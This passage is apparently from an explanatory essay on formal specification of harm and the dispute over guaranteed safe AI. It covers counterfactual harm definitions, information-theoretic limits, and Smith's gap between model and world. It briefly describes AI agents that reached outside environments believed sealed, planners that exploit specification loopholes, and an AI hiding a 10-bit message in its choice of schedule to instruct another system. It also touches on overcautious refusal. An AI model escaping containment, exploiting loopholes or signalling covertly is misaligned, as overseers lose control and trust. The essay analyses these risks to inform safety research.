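   this outcome rather than a better one
```

The second condition uses a careful definition of cause. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by a simple "what if" test, the heart attack didn't harm him. They instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him.

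The default distinguishes harm from a failure to help. If Batman leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than he would have been with one. In the United States, where waiters expect tips, it is reasonable to set the default at receiving one, so Batman has harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, he hasn't, even though the causal model and the utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. It probably helps a court, because both sides can see exactly what they disagree about, but a verifier can't start until somebody has chosen the default.

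The list of alternatives matters too. In another example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react. The car steers into a fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The default utility is 1. Beckers and colleagues call a harm *strict* if the alternative would not have led to something worse.

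| Options in the model | Did the car harm Bob? | Strictly? |
|---|---|---|
| steer into the fence, or do nothing | yes | no |
| the same two, or alert Bob, who says he would have avoided both | yes | yes |

The manufacturer would choose the first model and Bob the second. The definition doesn't settle which model is right, and Beckers and colleagues don't claim that it does.

An assistant has far more than three options. For almost any injured runner, some other message, such as "rest this Tuesday", would have prevented the injury. Under the definition, if the default is to stay uninjured, the assistant has harmed nearly every runner who gets hurt while following its plan. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, similarly objects that the definition can count harmless actions as harmful because it considers the worst case over all possible alternatives. The paper's own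 definition compares an action with a single default action, which somebody also has to choose.

The two definitions can disagree about the same facts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cures | 60% | 80% |
| Has no effect, so half of these patients die | 40% | 0% |
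| Kills | 0% | 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, and by their definition Treatment 1 harms no one, because it never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other. Four in five of the 20% of patients who die under Treatment 1 would presumably have survived with Treatment 2, so by this definition Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. If a rule said that a medical AI may harm at most 5% of patients, Treatment 1 would pass by the first definition and fail by the second. Treatment 1 is less harmful than Treatment 2 by both definitions, so a specification that only compares options may depend less on the choice of definition than one that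 sets a fixed limit.

Adding up harm across people also requires deciding whether it matters how the harm is distributed. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same total expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Beckers and colleagues note that people feel very differently about the two policies, so a limit on total expected harm would miss something people care about.

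Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because the causal models people need should have few variables. That is plausible for Bob's car, which they model with a handful of variables, but not for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

### Whether every specification of harm is incomplete

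Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims a much stronger result. The paper, a short summary of doctoral work for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, states a theorem that no specification can completely capture an external, ambiguous concept such as harm. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and S the specification. The theorem is:

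I(O; S) < H(O).

H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and I(O; S) is how much of it the specification removes. Young derives the inequality from the data processing inequality, the same law that limits what a model can learn from a prompt, together with the "externality" of harm. But the data processing inequality gives only "less than or equal to". By definition,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

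where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The strict inequality therefore means exactly that some uncertainty remains. That has to come from the assumption that harm is external to the specification, and anyone who thinks a complete specification is possible would reject that assumption. The theorem restates the sceptics' view in bits without giving a new reason to believe it.

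Even if the theorem is true, an incomplete specification can still be safe. For example, if two of eight equally likely actions are harmful, a cautious specification might forbid four, including both harmful ones. Without the specification, the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful is 0.81 bits. With it, the uncertainty is zero for permitted actions and one bit for forbidden ones, half of which are harmful, so the average is 0.5 bits. The specification supplies only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits, or 38%, yet it permits nothing harmful. Young proposes this percentage as a measure of how well an AI's specification matches the truth. By that measure, a specification that permits only the two harmful actions would score 100%, because knowing which actions it permits is enough to identify the harmful ones.

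*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes, in general terms, that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. Cautious rules that forbid everything harmful and still permit useful work are much harder to find for an assistant than for a lift, which has few actions available.

Young also reports a proof that a simplified version of the problem of checking one's own interpretation of a text is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The logic solvers behind tools such as Dafny face problems at least as hard and still solve many useful cases, so this is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Young proposes hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which would apply whatever the software does, like a circuit breaker. Such limits suit machines that cause harm by moving, but they don't prevent harm from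 bad advice.

### The gap between model and world

A specification may omit harms, and the world model may also be wrong. On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large group of Soviet missiles. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that proving the warning system's program correct would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the system's designers had not thought of the moon.

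Smith distinguishes the program, its specification, the model people use to write both, and the world. He would rather call a correctness proof a proof of "relative consistency" between the program and the specification. He adds that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation doesn't provide one, because a simulator is another model. This matters for guaranteed safe AI because testing a policy in a simulator can't reveal what the simulator leaves out.

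Smith's examples show that a specification can allow bad solutions or exclude good ones. A program meant to factor 14 can return 1 and 14 and still meet the specification A × B = C. If the specification also rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. A cold plastic bag could meet a contract that fixes a refrigerator's temperature, volume and power use, and so could a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would fail the same contract if a customer put a running toaster inside. Smith thinks people can use such contracts only because they read them with common sense.

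Paulson (2025), writing from inside the field of verification, replies to this kind of criticism in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Programmers routinely assume that the compiler is correct and the hardware won't melt, and people who verify a security design usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification". On this view, proofs are still worth using despite Smith's gap, but people should list their assumptions and check them by other means. Assumptions that nobody lists remain a difficulty. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' systems from environments that the companies believed to be sealed. A safety proof that relied on the seal would have been valid but useless.

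Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, goes further than Smith and attributes "virtually all" accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. The share was 44% in the British regulator's 34 control-system incidents, so "virtually all" may be too strong, but her claim and the regulator's figure both support Smith's view that proofs leave out a major source of failure.

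### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, raised similar doubts about verifying AI in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it used in AI safety alongside other methods, but thinks its advocates claim far too much.

He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for verification tools, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact would make any conclusion irrelevant. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely accept this, since they can instead verify the actions that a large network proposes. The criticism therefore applies only to proofs about the network itself, such as a proof of the limit on the controller's error in the power-grid example.

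His objection to the world model is harder to answer. He says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply where people can check the assumptions, as grid engineers can. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI only has to predict how one plan will turn out, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the verifier permits. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

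Other critics add that we have no complete set of rules for physics or biology, and that nobody can measure the exact state of a human body. Supporters answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and the proof can allow for every value below 50.

DNA synthesis shows the limits of this answer. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters suggest a narrower check for viruses, under which the machine would not make any sequence encoding a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. More seriously, it covers only one route to harm, so a sequence for a toxin might pass. Another suggestion is to make only sequences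 that a biosafety board has approved, leaving the board to judge what is safe.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so supporters recommend a monitor to check the model, along with a backup controller. Critics also object that a real guarantee would make both unnecessary. This is a better objection to the name, since many people will take "guaranteed" to mean guaranteed unconditionally.

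The critics' best argument is that advocates call guarantees necessary because AI is becoming powerful and general, but defend their feasibility with narrower systems such as power grids and supply chains. Some supporters concede that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. They answer that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of useful work, and that verified infrastructure would be harder for a rogue AI to attack. Both points are reasons to fund the research, but neither provides a specification for a general assistant.

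Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that the world could rely on narrow, verified tools instead of general AI. He expects machine learning to outperform ordinary software on the tasks it does best, so some risky systems would remain. A tool also becomes an agent when somebody runs it in a loop that prompts it for the next action and executes that action. A gatekeeper that requires a proof for each action would stop such an agent only on computers whose owners install one.

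Critics also point out that a proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. Supporters propose cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Inspectors would still have to trust the manufacturer or examine the hardware themselves, so the proof alone can't convince a suspicious government.

Both sides agreed that AI would make proofs easier to produce, but critics expected it to help much less with models and specifications. Language models have since become much better at proofs about software. There is less evidence on world models. Critics asked for a demonstration on a deployed physical system, which would be more persuasive than further argument.

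### Systems that look for gaps

Unlike most programs, a planning system may find faults in its specification, even without hostile intent, because it compares many plans. Suppose a specification wrongly permits one plan in a million. A system that tries one random plan will almost certainly miss the fault. A system that compares ten million independent random plans has a 99.995% chance of including at least one faulty plan, and will choose it if it scores best. A small gap that would be harmless in an ordinary program can therefore matter a great deal in a capable AI.

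*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifications for AI to contracts, as Rich and Waters did with ordinary requirements. It adds that structures outside individual contracts help people interpret what the contracts leave out, and proposes research on AI that could do the same. Smith similarly points out that a court may punish soldiers for obeying orders that violate basic moral principles. A formal verifier lacks the judgement expected of people in these cases, and anyone who added a component to interpret the specification sensibly would have to trust that component.

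A specification can leave a gap by allowing more than one correct answer. If 1,024 factory schedules all meet a specification, an AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of schedule, and perhaps pass instructions to another system. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI suggest requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification, so that the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. That may work for some mathematical problems, but most requests to an assistant have many good answers.

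A safety specification that can be satisfied completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, can reduce an AI's incentive to exploit flaws in it. An AI that must keep a grid's frequency within limits gains nothing from going further, whereas one that must maximise a safety score always has a reason to look for loopholes. This helps less if the AI also pursues another goal. A grid controller that earns money for its owner may still look for ways around every limit that reduces those earnings.

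People usually correct such faults after something goes wrong. Smith observes that programs come into use mostly because they have worked reliably for some time, and that this requires "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". He was thinking of missile defence, which nobody could test in a real war. Developers of general AI can learn quickly from common, minor failures, because millions of people use chatbots. But they can't learn in this way about a failure that would be irreversible, or about what a system does only once it has abilities that earlier systems lacked.

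### What could make safety easier to specify

A safety specification also has advantages over the specification of a program, because it can consist of prohibitions and leave out the useful work. The four conditions for the lift don't mention taking anyone to the right floor, and they don't need to, because they only restrict a controller that already exists. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a set of rules in order of priority, with a shorter core that a backup system maintains in situations the designers didn't plan for. The order helps settle conflicts, such as when the car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line.

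One specification can also serve many systems, as the formula for memory safety does. Hundreds of companies could use the same rule about which computers an AI agent may contact, and a shared rule gets more scrutiny than a private one. But any mistake in the rule would affect all of them, and each company would still have to check that its own network matches the rule's assumptions.

The third advantage is that a specification may forbid more than necessary. This does little harm with a lift, which can stand still until an engineer arrives. But it isn't always safe for a medical AI assistant to refuse to answer. Beckers and colleagues define harm so that a failure to act can cause it, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't.

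A cautious rule can also help an attacker. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses games in which an AI may advise both a defender and an attacker. An AI that lacks situational awareness can't give the defender as much help as possible without also doing as much harm as possible. In some of the games, the AI can choose what to reveal so that it helps the defender fully and the attacker not at all. In practice, whether it can do this depends on the information. A warning that a program needs an urgent update mainly helps its owner, but an exact description of the flaw helps the owner repair it and an attacker exploit it. A rule that forbids all such descriptions is easy to specify, but it also denies them to the owner who wants to repair the flaw.
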